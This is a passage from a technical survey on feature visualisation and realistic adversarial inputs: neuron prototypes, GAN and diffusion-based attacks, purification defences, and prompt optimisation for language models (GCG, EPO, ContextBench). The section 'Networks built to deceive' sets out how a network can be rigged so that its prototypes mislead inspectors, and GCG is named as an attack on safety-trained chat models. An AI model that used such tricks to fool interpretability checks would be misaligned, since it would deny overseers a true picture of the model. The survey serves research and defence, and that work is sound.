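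Some images looked like animals. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, some resembled monkeys and nurses that the test monkey often met. The generator had presumably never encountered those nurses, so a real resemblance would suggest that the likeness came from the neurons. But people who know whom the monkey meets can easily see a familiar face in a blurred picture.

Ponce and colleagues suggest that the approach could reveal the internal representations of any system whose input a generative model can capture. Even then, the generator might add features that only occur alongside the important ones.

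### The same neuron with two generators

Changing the generator while keeping the neuron the same tests this directly. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, did this with two macaques. They used DGN-AM's generator, which they call DeePSim, and BigGAN, whose images are much more realistic (an FID against ImageNet of 10, compared with 197 for DeePSim). But DeePSim was much better at reconstructing arbitrary photographs, while BigGAN tended to draw an object whatever the target was.

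In each session, Wang and Ponce selected a recording site and ran two searches, one per generator, with the images mixed at random. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and its score was the site's firing rate shortly afterwards. For one site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN a bird-like creature on grass. The two images produced about equally strong responses at the site, and both contained a similar curved edge, which was the bird's neck in BigGAN's image. This suggests that the rest of the bird and the grass came mostly from BigGAN.

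Across all sites, the agreement was real but weak. Wang and Ponce estimated which parts of each image best accounted for the firing rate, then compared the maps. The median correlation was 0.13 for two searches at the same site and 0.004 for searches at different sites. Whole images had an average similarity of 0.414 when they came from the same site and 0.397 when they came from different sites, with a spread of about 0.08 within each group. Most of what a viewer notices in such an image may therefore depend on the generator.

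The searches also differed in how often they succeeded, where success meant a statistically significant rise in firing rate. V1 is the first visual area of the cortex, V4 is an intermediate area, and PIT (posterior inferotemporal cortex) is a higher one.

| Area | Sessions | Successes with DeePSim | Successes with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| PIT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

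BigGAN, the more realistic generator, failed in V1, where neurons typically respond to simple features such as oriented edges. Someone using only BigGAN might have concluded that these neurons couldn't be driven much harder, but DeePSim drove them harder every time.

Wang and Ponce ran the same comparison on units of artificial networks. DeePSim gave higher activations than BigGAN in every layer they tested, including the final layer that classifies objects, so the realistic prior excluded the images that activated these units most. Activation alone can't show whether those images reveal a unit's normal function or just its behaviour on unusual textures. The generators also differ in architecture, training and code size, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

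### Do prototypes help people predict a unit's response?

If a prototype explains a unit, a person who has studied it should be able to predict which new images will activate that unit. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes a task that tests this, where people see visualisations of a unit and then try to tell images that activate it strongly from those that activate it weakly.

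They cite two discouraging results from 2021. Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images from a popular method were significantly less informative than natural images. Zimmermann and colleagues tested people's "causal understanding" of activations and found no evidence that a widely used method did better than simple alternatives. Both studies tested hand-designed priors of the kind Olah and colleagues recommend.

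The results therefore don't apply directly to DGN-AM or diffusion models. Since natural images were more informative, more natural-looking prototypes might do better too. But a high score in this task could be misleading. If a unit responds to lawn mowers and the generator adds grass to its prototype, looking for grass will help people pick the right photographs, because real mowers often stand on it. Testing what the unit uses requires images in which mower and grass appear separately.

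The comparison with natural images still applies. Searching a dataset takes little compute and involves no generator, so a prototype is worth making only if it shows something that the best real examples don't.

### Do prototypes activate the network in the normal way?

Geirhos and colleagues also took prototypes for the final layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, and compared the activity the prototypes caused in each layer with the activity caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different classes.

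The prototypes scored near 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network. In these layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to photographs of pizza as to prototypes for "cat". The scores rose only in the last third. The prototypes' unfamiliar style doesn't seem enough to explain the low scores, because photographs from a dataset that contains no ImageNet classes were much more like each other in most layers.

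This experiment again used Olah-style prototypes. Images from a good generator would probably score higher, because the check measures similarity to photographs of the class. But a generator that drew an ordinary cat regardless of the classifier would also score very well. Geirhos and colleagues say that passing the check is necessary for a trustworthy method but not sufficient.

The mismatch can come from a particular method. Tagade and Rumbelow responded to this criticism in *Prototype Generation* (2023), where they reported images optimised without a learned generator that produced internal activations close to those of natural images. MACO, another method from 2023, splits an image into waves, each with a strength and a position. It fixes the strengths at values meant to keep the image close to natural ones and optimises only the positions, so the search can't fill the image with unusually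 strong fine detail. The constraint contains no information about which objects occur together, so it can't add grass to a lawn mower, but it doesn't prevent repeated fragments either.

### Networks built to deceive

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can make its prototypes show almost anything. They added a small detector whose output E is 1 for photographs and 0 for images produced during a visualisation search. In outline, if F is a unit that responds to feathers, D one that responds to doughnuts and k a very large number, the new unit is

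A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

For a photograph, E = 1 and the first term is zero, so A equals F. During a search, E = 0 and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, while its prototype shows a doughnut. Manipulating the whole final layer in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The trick works because the detector distinguishes the two kinds of image 99.5% of the time. Realistic prototypes should be harder to detect, though an attacker could train a detector on a particular generator's output. A second trick, which needs no detector, adds units that stay inactive unless the activation exceeds the highest value seen with natural images. Weak priors usually produce activations that high, so a learned prior that keeps them within the natural range should weaken this attack. Geirhos and colleagues tested neither trick against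 a learned generator.

### What a maximum can't reveal

Their theoretical objection applies whichever prior is used. A prototype shows where a function reaches its maximum but gives very little information about its other values. Two units could have the same lowest-scoring image, with a score of 0, and the same highest-scoring image, with a score of 1. Along a path from the first image to the second, one unit's score might stay near 0 until the very end, while the other's might jump to nearly 1 at the start. Halfway along, one score would be close to 0 and the other close to 1. The safest guess for either unit is 0.5, which a person could make without seeing the images.

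Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem affects neural networks in general, including trained ones, and even much simpler functions. Without further knowledge of a function, knowing its highest and lowest points doesn't guarantee a better prediction of its value elsewhere than guessing halfway between the two. Searching over codes doesn't avoid this result, since f(G(z)) is itself a neural network.

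The theorem concerns guarantees, so a prototype may still be useful for well-behaved functions. In the monkey experiments, similarity to the evolved images predicted responses, which suggests that some functions are well behaved. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using prototypes to form hypotheses and other methods, including real examples, to test them.

An experiment in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues follows that order. They used DGN-AM to find images for which a captioning network would output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds. The generator could have caused this omission, so they edited the bird out of a real photograph that the network had captioned correctly. The network's caption still included a bird, confirming on a real scene that a branch could be enough.

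## Can an adversarial input also be realistic?

The altered photographs that Szegedy and colleagues made look normal only because they are real photographs with tiny changes. Fooling images are optimised without a limit on how much they change, and they end up resembling nothing. One can instead search a generator's codes for a more natural error, a complete generated picture that people assign to one class and a classifier to another.

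Write h(x) for the label that a classifier gives an image x, and o(x) for the label that people give it. The search looks for a code z with

h(G(z)) ≠ o(G(z)).

A computer can compute h thousands of times, but finding o means asking people. Every method therefore uses a substitute for o during the search, and the results are only as reliable as that substitute.

### Staying close to a given picture

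Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used closeness in code space as the substitute. They trained a GAN and then an inverter E, a network that turns an image back into a code. Given an image x, they looked for the nearest code that changes the label:

minimise ‖z − E(x)‖ subject to h(G(z)) ≠ h(x).

If the code changes only slightly, G(z) should still belong to the same class as x. The search tried random codes around E(x) and needed only the classifier's labels, so it also worked on a random forest, which is made of decision trees and has no gradient.

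The resulting changes are easy to describe. Dimming the vertical stroke of a handwritten "5" led one network to classify it as "3". The search sharpened roofs and narrowed buildings to change the label from "church" to "tower".

More accurate classifiers also tended to need a larger code change before their label changed. The average change was 1.24 for the random forest, which labelled 90.45% of test digits correctly, and 1.61 for a convolutional network with 98.71% accuracy. Across 80 classifiers, this distance was strongly correlated with accuracy, so it could help to compare classifiers without labelled test images.

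This correlation may also arise because an accurate classifier keeps the label "5" until the picture really looks like a "3", at which point the new label is correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their outputs seemed to have changed class. In some church pictures, the changes turned a tree into a tower, so "tower" is a fair answer.

The pilot study can't establish how often this happened, because it was small and its questionnaire didn't ask which digit people saw. It covered 20 digits, with 13 responses to each question. People thought 88% of the images made for the random forest looked handwritten, and 71% of those made for the network.

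### Asking people for the true label

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) built images from scratch instead of altering a given one. Their generator was an AC-GAN, which takes a code and a requested class. The requested class stood in for o, and the AC-GAN's own classifier had to assign the image to that class. A penalty kept each code near a random starting point, so different runs gave different pictures.

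A second classifier's agreement doesn't guarantee that an image looks right to people, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out. Song and colleagues therefore asked five crowd workers to label each image or mark it as showing no class, and took the majority vote. On real handwritten digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time.

The experiments covered two kinds of defended network. A certified network comes with a proof that, for a stated share of images, no change below a given size can alter the label the network assigns. Here the limit was 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversarially trained network has learned from both adversarial and ordinary inputs.

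| Network under test | Success of small changes | Success of code search, counting only images people labelled as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, first certified network | At most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Digits, second certified network | At most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Digits, adversarially trained | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers, adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Gender of faces, adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% |

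The two columns measure different things, since the code search can change the whole picture. Song and colleagues note that their results don't break the certificates, which cover only small changes. But the results do show that robustness to small changes gives little protection against realistic images that lie further away.

Every image in the two certified tests fooled the network by design, so the remaining 11–13% failed because people did not accept them. Acceptance varied by digit. For the second certified network, people accepted 96.3% of the images meant to show an 8, but only 57.3% of those meant to show a 1.

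Some failures of this sort are unavoidable, because a search for disagreement between h and o finds the generator's mistakes as well as the classifier's. Suppose the generator draws the wrong digit 1% of the time, and the classifier reads those drawings correctly but misreads 2% of the good ones. Among images generated from random codes, a third of those whose label differs from the requested digit will be the generator's mistakes. If the classifier misreads only 0.2% of the good drawings, the share rises to 83%. Testing a more accurate classifier this way therefore requires a more accurate generator.

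Another result suggests that the accepted images were not simply ambiguous. Song and colleagues tested the digits that fooled the adversarially trained network on a network of the same design with ordinary training. It labelled 95.1% of them correctly, so most of the errors were specific to the network that the search had targeted.

An image can show the intended class and still look artificial. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) uses a stricter standard, calling a set of inputs realistic only if people can't reliably tell it from the real data. Song and colleagues' synthetic digits don't meet this standard, because workers shown one beside a real digit picked out the synthetic one 77–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers were even better, at 88–93%, at picking out real digits with enough added noise to fool the same networks about as often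 as the synthetic ones did.

A stronger generator narrows both gaps. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) used StyleGAN to make 4,800 adversarial pictures of scenes and objects, and 99.2% of majority votes matched the intended label. The pictures scored less than 4% lower for realism than StyleGAN's ordinary output.

### What diffusion-based methods hold fixed

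Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *AdvDiffuser*, object that changing a GAN's code alters the content of a picture in ways people notice. Their method instead uses a diffusion model and pushes the image slightly towards misclassification after each denoising step. Each push is smaller than the noise at that step, so later steps can remove anything conspicuous.

If the search begins from a photograph, it keeps the main object nearly fixed and changes the surroundings. It locates the object with a heat map, computed from the classifier under test, of the regions that most support the correct label. This is a weakness because if the classifier recognises boats by the water around them, the search may keep the water nearly fixed and change the boat.

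In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024) present ScoreAG, a method that guides a diffusion model conditioned on class labels. ScoreAG can generate a new image of a fixed class, or start from a photograph and guide the result towards it without a hard limit on the change. In both cases, a second guidance term steers the image towards a wrong label.

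In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) keep the individual fixed, such as one particular corgi, but let its pose and setting vary. They train a diffusion model on pictures of that individual, some of them synthetic. They then sample from the distribution q* described earlier, using this model as the prior p and a score that favours the wrong label.

| Method | What stays fixed | What people judged |
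|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | One picture, approximately | 71–88% of digits looked handwritten |
| Song and colleagues | A requested class | 84–91% showed that class |
| Chen and colleagues | A requested class, or the main object in a photograph | No human labels with the results for new faces |
| Kollovieh and colleagues, new images | A requested class | 70% showed that class |
| Kollovieh and colleagues, altered photographs | One photograph, approximately | 94% still showed the original class |
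| Zhang and colleagues | One individual or object | Similarity to the original of 0.88–0.97 on a scale up to 1 |

Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 99.1% on the same face classifier that Song and colleagues had tested, compared with 91.1% for the AC-GAN. But the AC-GAN's figure counts only images that people accepted, so the comparison may favour the newer method. FID also improved, from 15.6 to 8.4.

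Kollovieh and colleagues argue that human studies should be standard for this kind of work, and their own results support this. Sixty people labelled 200 small images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes. They recognised 94% of the diffusion model's ordinary images but only 70% of its adversarial ones, all of which the classifier had got wrong. We would expect such a drop if the search also selects the generator's mistakes. Each percentage is based on 50 images, so the true rate for adversarial images could easily be anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

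Altering a photograph gave much better results than generating one from scratch. The average change was 36% larger than the usual limit for small-change attacks on these images. People still recognised 94% of the altered photographs, but the classifier's accuracy on them was 2%. ScoreAG also lowered the accuracy of four adversarially trained networks to 39–48%, whereas a strong small-change attack left it at 68–72%.

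The search also succeeded more often when the prior covered varied pictures of an individual or object instead of centring on one photograph. Zhang and colleagues tested 26 individuals and objects with 30 wrong labels each. Their method, which uses the wider prior, produced the chosen wrong label in 97.8% of cases, compared with 59.2% for the same approach with a single-photograph prior. The wider prior includes more poses and settings in which the classifier errs, so more of the plausible pictures also score highly.

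The errors were still mostly specific to one network. On eight other networks, the chosen label was among the top five predictions in at most 11.5% of cases. The figures also depend on selection, because Zhang and colleagues drew ten samples for each attempt and kept the best.

### Errors on the data manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, asked how realistic errors relate to the noise-like kind. They make four claims:

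1. Ordinary adversarial inputs leave the data manifold.
2. Adversarial inputs also exist on the manifold.
3. Robustness to on-manifold inputs amounts to generalisation, which means accuracy on new data.
4. Better generalisation does not reduce robustness to ordinary adversarial inputs.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how all four can be true at once. Every real point has the form (z, 0). Let its true class be A when z is above 0, and let the classifier output A when x₁ + 10·x₂ is above 0.5. The classifier's boundary then crosses the axis at z = 0.5, slightly away from the true boundary at z = 0.

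The classifier correctly labels the point (1.5, 0) as A. The shortest move that changes the label is only 0.1 long and ends near (1.49, −0.10), almost perpendicular to the axis. If the point stays on the axis, it has to move a full unit, until its first coordinate is just below 0.5, before the label changes. The true class there is still A, so the classifier mislabels a point that could appear in any test set.

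More training data should move the crossing towards 0, where the errors on the axis disappear. But x₂ is zero in every training example, so more data can't correct the slope of 10. Moving (1.5, 0) off the axis by 0.15 can still change its label.

To test the first claim, Stutz and colleagues needed data with a known manifold, so they generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with random shifts, shears, rotations and changes of size. They made 4,377 ordinary adversarial inputs and, for each, searched for the nearest image that the same process could generate. This was almost always the original letter, so the adversarial change pointed nearly at right angles to the manifold.

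Almost any direction chosen without regard to the manifold would look perpendicular to it, so the right angle alone doesn't show that adversarial search is biased towards leaving the manifold. Each image has 784 pixels, but the search for the nearest letter kept the typeface and class constant and could adjust only about six numbers. A random direction in 784 dimensions has only about √(6/784), or 9%, of its length along a six-dimensional surface.

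To test the third and fourth claims, Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As test error fell, searches confined to the manifold succeeded less often. Ordinary adversarial inputs continued to succeed about as often, except against networks with adversarial training. The fourth claim covers only this comparison, between networks of the same design trained on different amounts of data. They accept that networks of different designs may differ in both accuracy and robustness.

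Removing every error would make a classifier robust on the manifold, but one with high test accuracy and a few remaining errors can still be vulnerable at many points. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the boundary crosses the axis at 0.05. Only about 2% of points are then misclassified, but a short search along the manifold could find an error starting from another 33%. These are correctly labelled points of class A that lie within one unit of the region where errors occur. Points below 0 don't count, because moving them into that region would change their true class.

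### When the manifold is only an approximation

The third claim is close to true by definition if the manifold is the real one, since an error there is an error on possible data. It is less certain when a generator is used in place of the real manifold. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class of handwriting, clothing and face images, combining a variational autoencoder with a GAN. They used the generator's class in place of o, so they counted anything from the "pullover" generator as a pullover without asking people to check.

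The generators produced some irregular letters, and most of the adversarial faces were not very realistic. For the faces, the success rate of on-manifold attacks still fell as test error fell. This correlation is therefore not proof that the inputs lie on the manifold, because it also appears when many of them clearly don't. The correlation was weaker for clothing, and Stutz and colleagues suggest this is because the generated inputs were too unlike the classifier's real errors.

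The flawed generator from earlier, G(z) = (z, 0.1z²), shows how this can go wrong. If the classifier's boundary is at exactly 0, it labels every real point correctly. On the generator's outputs, however, the classifier's score is z + z², which is positive for every z below −1, so it mislabels these points as A. About 16% of random codes fall in this region, so a search of the generator's range would report many on-manifold errors in a classifier that makes none on real data.

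A training experiment supports this diagnosis. Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on adversarial inputs from the manifold, which should improve accuracy if those inputs resemble real data. With the true manifold for letters, accuracy improved substantially, especially when training images were scarce. With learned generators, the benefit was smaller for handwriting and faded for clothing. When they replaced the generators with known transformations such as shifts and rotations, the benefit returned for both. This suggests that the weaker results came from the generators' approximation of the manifold rather than from a flaw in the argument, although shifts and rotations cover only a few of the ways garments differ.

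### The same search as an explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for a classifier to give it another label. Zhao and colleagues' search already produces one, since it finds the nearest plausible picture that the classifier labels differently. Someone who wants an explanation looks at what changed in the picture, rather than at the error in its new label.

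The generative prior largely excludes faint noise, so the change is usually something a person can describe, such as a longer stroke or a missing object.

Human labels help to interpret the result. If turning a closed loop into an open one changes both the classifier's label and the one a person would give, the classifier has relied on a feature that matters to the class. If only the classifier's label changes, the classifier has probably relied on a spurious feature, one that accompanies a class in the training data without defining it.

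In an example from Kollovieh and colleagues, a classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a tiger shark. When ScoreAG removed a small fish from the scene, the label changed to hammerhead. The shark looked the same, so the classifier seems to have used the fish as evidence for "tiger shark". One colour value changed by 188 on the 0–255 scale, so a search limited to small changes could not have produced this picture. When ordinary attacks were allowed changes this large, they covered the picture in visible noise or destroyed its content.

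One picture can't establish that the classifier depends on the fish. ScoreAG also altered other minor details, and one of these might have changed the prediction. The diffusion model might also have removed the fish because small fish seldom accompany hammerheads in its training data, just as a generator might add grass to a picture of a lawn mower. A direct test would remove only the fish from several real photographs of tiger sharks, then add fish to photographs of hammerheads. Augustin and colleagues made a comparable check by finding real photographs of waffles that CLIP mislabelled as waffle irons.

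### Can a generator filter out adversarial inputs?

If ordinary adversarial inputs lie off the manifold, moving each input back onto it before classification might remove them. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, tried this with a GAN trained on unaltered images. For each input x, they search for the code that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

and pass G(z) to the classifier in place of x. This is the image-recovery method of Bora and colleagues with every pixel measured. It needs no change to the classifier and no knowledge of how an attacker works. Samangouei and colleagues report that it was consistently effective against several attacks.

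In the two-dimensional example, with a perfect generator and the original boundary at 0.5, the adversarial point (1.49, −0.10) moves back to (1.49, 0), and the classifier labels it correctly. But (0.3, 0) is already on the axis, so it doesn't move, and the classifier still mislabels it. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) similarly notes that adversarial images from a generative model may defeat Defense-GAN because they contain no separate disturbance for it to remove.

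A flawed generator can also cause errors on inputs that nobody has altered. The curved generator moves the real point (−2, 0) to about (−1.87, 0.35), which raises the score from −2 to 1.6 and turns a correct answer into an error. Nobody knows in advance which inputs an attacker has altered, so every input has to go through the filter and run this risk.

It can also be hard to tell whether such a filter works. Most attacks follow the classifier's gradient, so a filter that blocks the gradient without removing the errors can look stronger than it is. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways this happens. A step in the defence may have no usable gradient, random choices may make the gradient unreliable, or a long chain of computations may make it vanish or explode.

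*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (2018) calls blocked gradients a necessary but not sufficient part of any defence, and gives projection onto a GAN's range as a notable example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued against this view in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They developed ways around each kind of blocked gradient and circumvented seven of nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

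Stutz and colleagues report that the same work produced adversarial inputs on a learned manifold and found only adversarial training to be effective. The first finding matters for Defense-GAN because, if the generator's range contains images that the classifier gets wrong, even perfect projection onto that range leaves them unchanged.

### Purification with diffusion models

Later work on this approach, called adversarial purification, replaced the GAN with other generative models. *DiffAttack* (2023) traces the sequence from GANs to models that predict one pixel at a time, and then to diffusion models. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds some noise to the input and then runs the denoising steps to get a clean picture.

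The noise works because it makes nearby images hard to tell apart. If we add normal noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of one of two images at distance d, an ideal observer will correctly identify which image it was with probability Φ(d/2σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. That is 69% when d equals σ and only 54% when d is a fifth of σ. When d is ten times σ, the observer is almost never wrong. Enough noise therefore hides a small adversarial change but leaves large differences, such as those between a cat and a truck, easy to see.

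The noise that DiffPure adds to a picture hides real details as well as adversarial changes of the same size. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the amount of noise as the central choice in the method. Too little leaves the adversarial change in place, and too much removes what the picture shows. DiffPure is also slow, and colour changes can defeat it.

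Kollovieh and colleagues measured how much purification helps on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knows the classifier but can't see the purifier. The comparison with adversarially trained networks is approximate because some of those networks are larger.

| Protection | Accuracy on unaltered images | After a small-change attack | After ScoreAG's realistic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% |
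| Adversarial training, four networks | 92–93% | 68–72% | 39–48% |
| ADP, an earlier purifier | 93.1% | 85.5% | – |
| DiffPure | 89.0% | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| ScoreAG used as a purifier | 93.9% | 90.3% | 90.7% |

The last column is surprising because projection should leave a realistic adversarial input unchanged. Purification differs from projection in that it adds random noise and draws a new image nearby, so it changes even a plausible input. If the classifier errs only in a narrow region, the new image will usually fall outside it. In the two-dimensional example, a classifier whose boundary lies at 0.05 misclassifies (0.03, 0), but a random shift along the axis would probably move the point out of the region between 0 and 0.05. The shift might also move the point below 0 and change its true class, which is one way purification can lower accuracy on unaltered images.

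These figures are weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows about the purifier. The DiffPure paper also tested against such an attacker by computing gradients through the whole denoising process, and still reported large improvements over earlier defences. *DiffAttack* then argued that existing attacks had failed against diffusion purification because of vanishing or exploding gradients, memory limits and randomness. It proposed an attack designed around these obstacles and reported success. The textbook lists both vanishing or exploding gradients and randomness as ways to block a gradient, so part of the apparent protection came from the difficulty of running the attack, as it had with the defences of 2018.

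Kollovieh and colleagues accept that purification becomes less effective when the attacker can compute gradients through it. They argue that their test conditions are closer to real use, where an attacker may not have access to the purifier, but they advise against relying on their method alone. Their 90% is best read as the accuracy purification can restore when the attacker doesn't know about it.

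Newer purifiers guide the denoising so that the cleaned picture stays close to the input. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes such guidance as the focus of current research, but says that guided methods still lack basic recommendations for evaluation, which unguided methods received in 2023. However, when Kollovieh and colleagues strengthened the guidance towards the input beyond a certain point, accuracy fell because the output began to reproduce the adversarial change.

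The method of Zhang and colleagues produces images that have no clean original to recover. In 2025 they suggested adversarial training, detection of AI-generated images and combinations of defences as possible responses. Detection would check where a picture came from rather than what it shows, and it would not help with real photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

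## What changes when the input is text?

The searches described so far changed pixels, codes or noise by small amounts, which isn't possible with text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers, and every later operation is differentiable. Gradient ascent can therefore adjust the embeddings, but a small step from one token's embedding almost always ends at a point that matches no token.

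### Mixing tokens

One workaround lets each position in the prompt hold a weighted mixture of tokens. Ordinary gradient ascent adjusts the weights, and at the end the nearest real token replaces each mixture. That last step can undo everything. Suppose one position holds "cat" with weight w and "dog" with weight 1 − w, and the score is

f = 4w(1 − w).

Ascent settles at w = 0.5, where f = 1, but either real word on its own scores 0.

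Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) describe in *Fluent dreaming for language models* how earlier work on BERT, Google's language model, ran into this problem. Mixtures had worked moderately well on smaller models. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) returns to gradient descent over tokens to label a model's internal features, but handles only single-token labels and fairly simple features.

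In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) searched for prompts that would make a GPT model continue with a chosen word. They optimised the prompt embeddings while keeping them close to real tokens. They compared this to visualising the classes of an image classifier, and did not aim to produce realistic text.

Their best-known finding came from a side investigation in which they grouped the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre. They kept getting the same few strange tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", and many of these had embeddings close to the average of all the embeddings. When prompted to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a GPT model output "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that such tokens entered the vocabulary from scraped web pages but rarely appeared in the models' training text.

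A prompt can consist entirely of valid tokens and still be unlike anything the model has learned to handle. Mixing tokens may make this more likely, because a blend of many tokens lies near the average embedding, where the nearest real token could be one the model has not learned to use.

### Proposing swaps and testing them

The other workaround keeps real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. Let g be the gradient of f with respect to the embedding at some position, and let v_a and v_b be the embeddings of tokens a and b. Replacing a with b should change the score by about

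(v_b − v_a) · g.

One backward pass gives g for every position. For a 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,257, that is enough to rate about 600,000 possible single-token swaps.

The estimate assumes that f is linear between the two tokens, so it can be badly wrong. In the example above, the slope at "cat" (w = 1) is −4, so the estimated change in score from switching to "dog" is +4, but the true change is zero. The search therefore uses the estimate to shortlist swaps, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the best. The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), came from work in 2023 on attacking safety-trained chat models.

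Nothing in this procedure favours readable text, and the results are usually gibberish. *Evil twins are not that evil*, an analysis of unreadable machine-generated prompts for six language models, found that the last token is often intelligible and strongly affects what the model writes next. Some earlier tokens can be removed with little effect. They are probably there only because the search fixes the prompt's length, so it would be a mistake to read meaning into every token.

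### Adding a fluency term

A language model can supply the likelihood term directly, because it computes a probability for any text. It gives a probability for each token given the ones before it, and the logarithms add up:

log p(t) = Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

For a text of n tokens, the average H = −log p(t)/n is its cross-entropy, and e^H is its perplexity. Lower values mean more predictable text. Thompson and colleagues maximise

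f(t) − λH(t),

where λ sets the weight of fluency. Multiplying by n/λ turns this into βf + log p, the likelihood-term search from earlier, with β = n/λ.

They found that the best λ varies a lot between features, so their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), doesn't commit to one. It keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens, each competing under a different λ from 0.1 to 10, which corresponds to a β from 120 down to 1.2. The search starts from random tokens and repeats three steps:

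1. Backpropagate the whole objective, including the fluency term, and shortlist 512 tokens for each position in each prompt.
2. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced from the shortlist.
3. Run the model on all 256 variants, and for each λ keep the one that does best.

After 300 rounds, which take about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, the surviving prompts show the trade-off between activation and fluency. Every 30 rounds, EPO discards all but one prompt, because the search often gets stuck on prompts that no single swap can improve.

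Thompson and colleagues tested this on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, and used the same model to measure the prompts' fluency. In one search, they looked for prompts that would make "dog" the next token. They scored each prompt by subtracting the model's highest output for any other token from its output for "dog", so a positive score means "dog" is the most likely next token. They rejected any prompt containing "dog", because otherwise the search often produced prompts that just repeated the word.

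| Prompt | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | 72 | −1.58 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 91 | 0.97 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 208 | 3.24 |
| canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The | 6,718 | 4.57 |

12-token passages from Pythia's training text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a perplexity of about 40. One standard deviation above that average is a perplexity of 121, so the first two prompts are ordinary by this measure. Changing "a" to "your" was enough to make "dog" the most likely continuation. Most of the later gain in score came with a sharp drop in readability.

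### A neuron for examples

The most informative case was neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on it 60 times from different random prompts. One resulting prompt was "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", with a cross-entropy of 3.48 and an activation of 7.34. Other prompts ended in "eg", "i.e" or the Spanish "ejemplo", and some contained misspellings such as "Exsample".

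A search through real text could have found most of these, but probably not "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if", which combines three such phrases and still has a cross-entropy of only 3.81. Prompts like this suggest that the neuron detects several phrases separately and responds more strongly when more of them are present. The highest activation, 10.16, came from a much less readable prompt with a cross-entropy of 8.16.

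This describes only the neuron's strongest responses. Many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5, and the link with examples became consistent only above that. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so someone who ran EPO once could easily have missed the pattern. For another neuron, in layer 3, EPO found prompts with higher activations than the best example from the dataset, but they mixed list numbers, words for components and the word "depending", and no clear interpretation emerged.

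Thompson and colleagues also measured how much EPO gains over searching real text when its prompts have to stay plausible. They picked 350 random directions in the model's internal activity, 50 in each of seven layers, and looked for prompts that pushed the activity along them. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO's prompts pushed the activity further than the best passages from 100 million tokens of real text. With cross-entropy held below 6 to keep EPO's prompts plausible, the real passages did slightly better.

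### ContextBench and ADAPT

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) built *ContextBench* to compare such methods on 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the goal is to activate a chosen feature of a sparse autoencoder. The benchmark scores only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because very low values often mean that the text repeats one word.

They also extended EPO in two ways. EPO-Assist periodically has GPT-4o rewrite the current prompts and adds the rewrites to the candidate prompts. EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation and a random selection of others, then has a second model rewrite the rest using the text on both sides. Both can change several tokens at once instead of swapping one at a time.

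The table covers about 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. An activation of 1 equals the activation on the strongest example in a training corpus.

| Source of the prompts | Average activation | Features with a prompt in the permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 101 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 101 |
| EPO | 3.11 | 101 |
| GCG, no fluency term | 2.11 | 80 |
| Strongly activating corpus examples | 0.85 | 99 |
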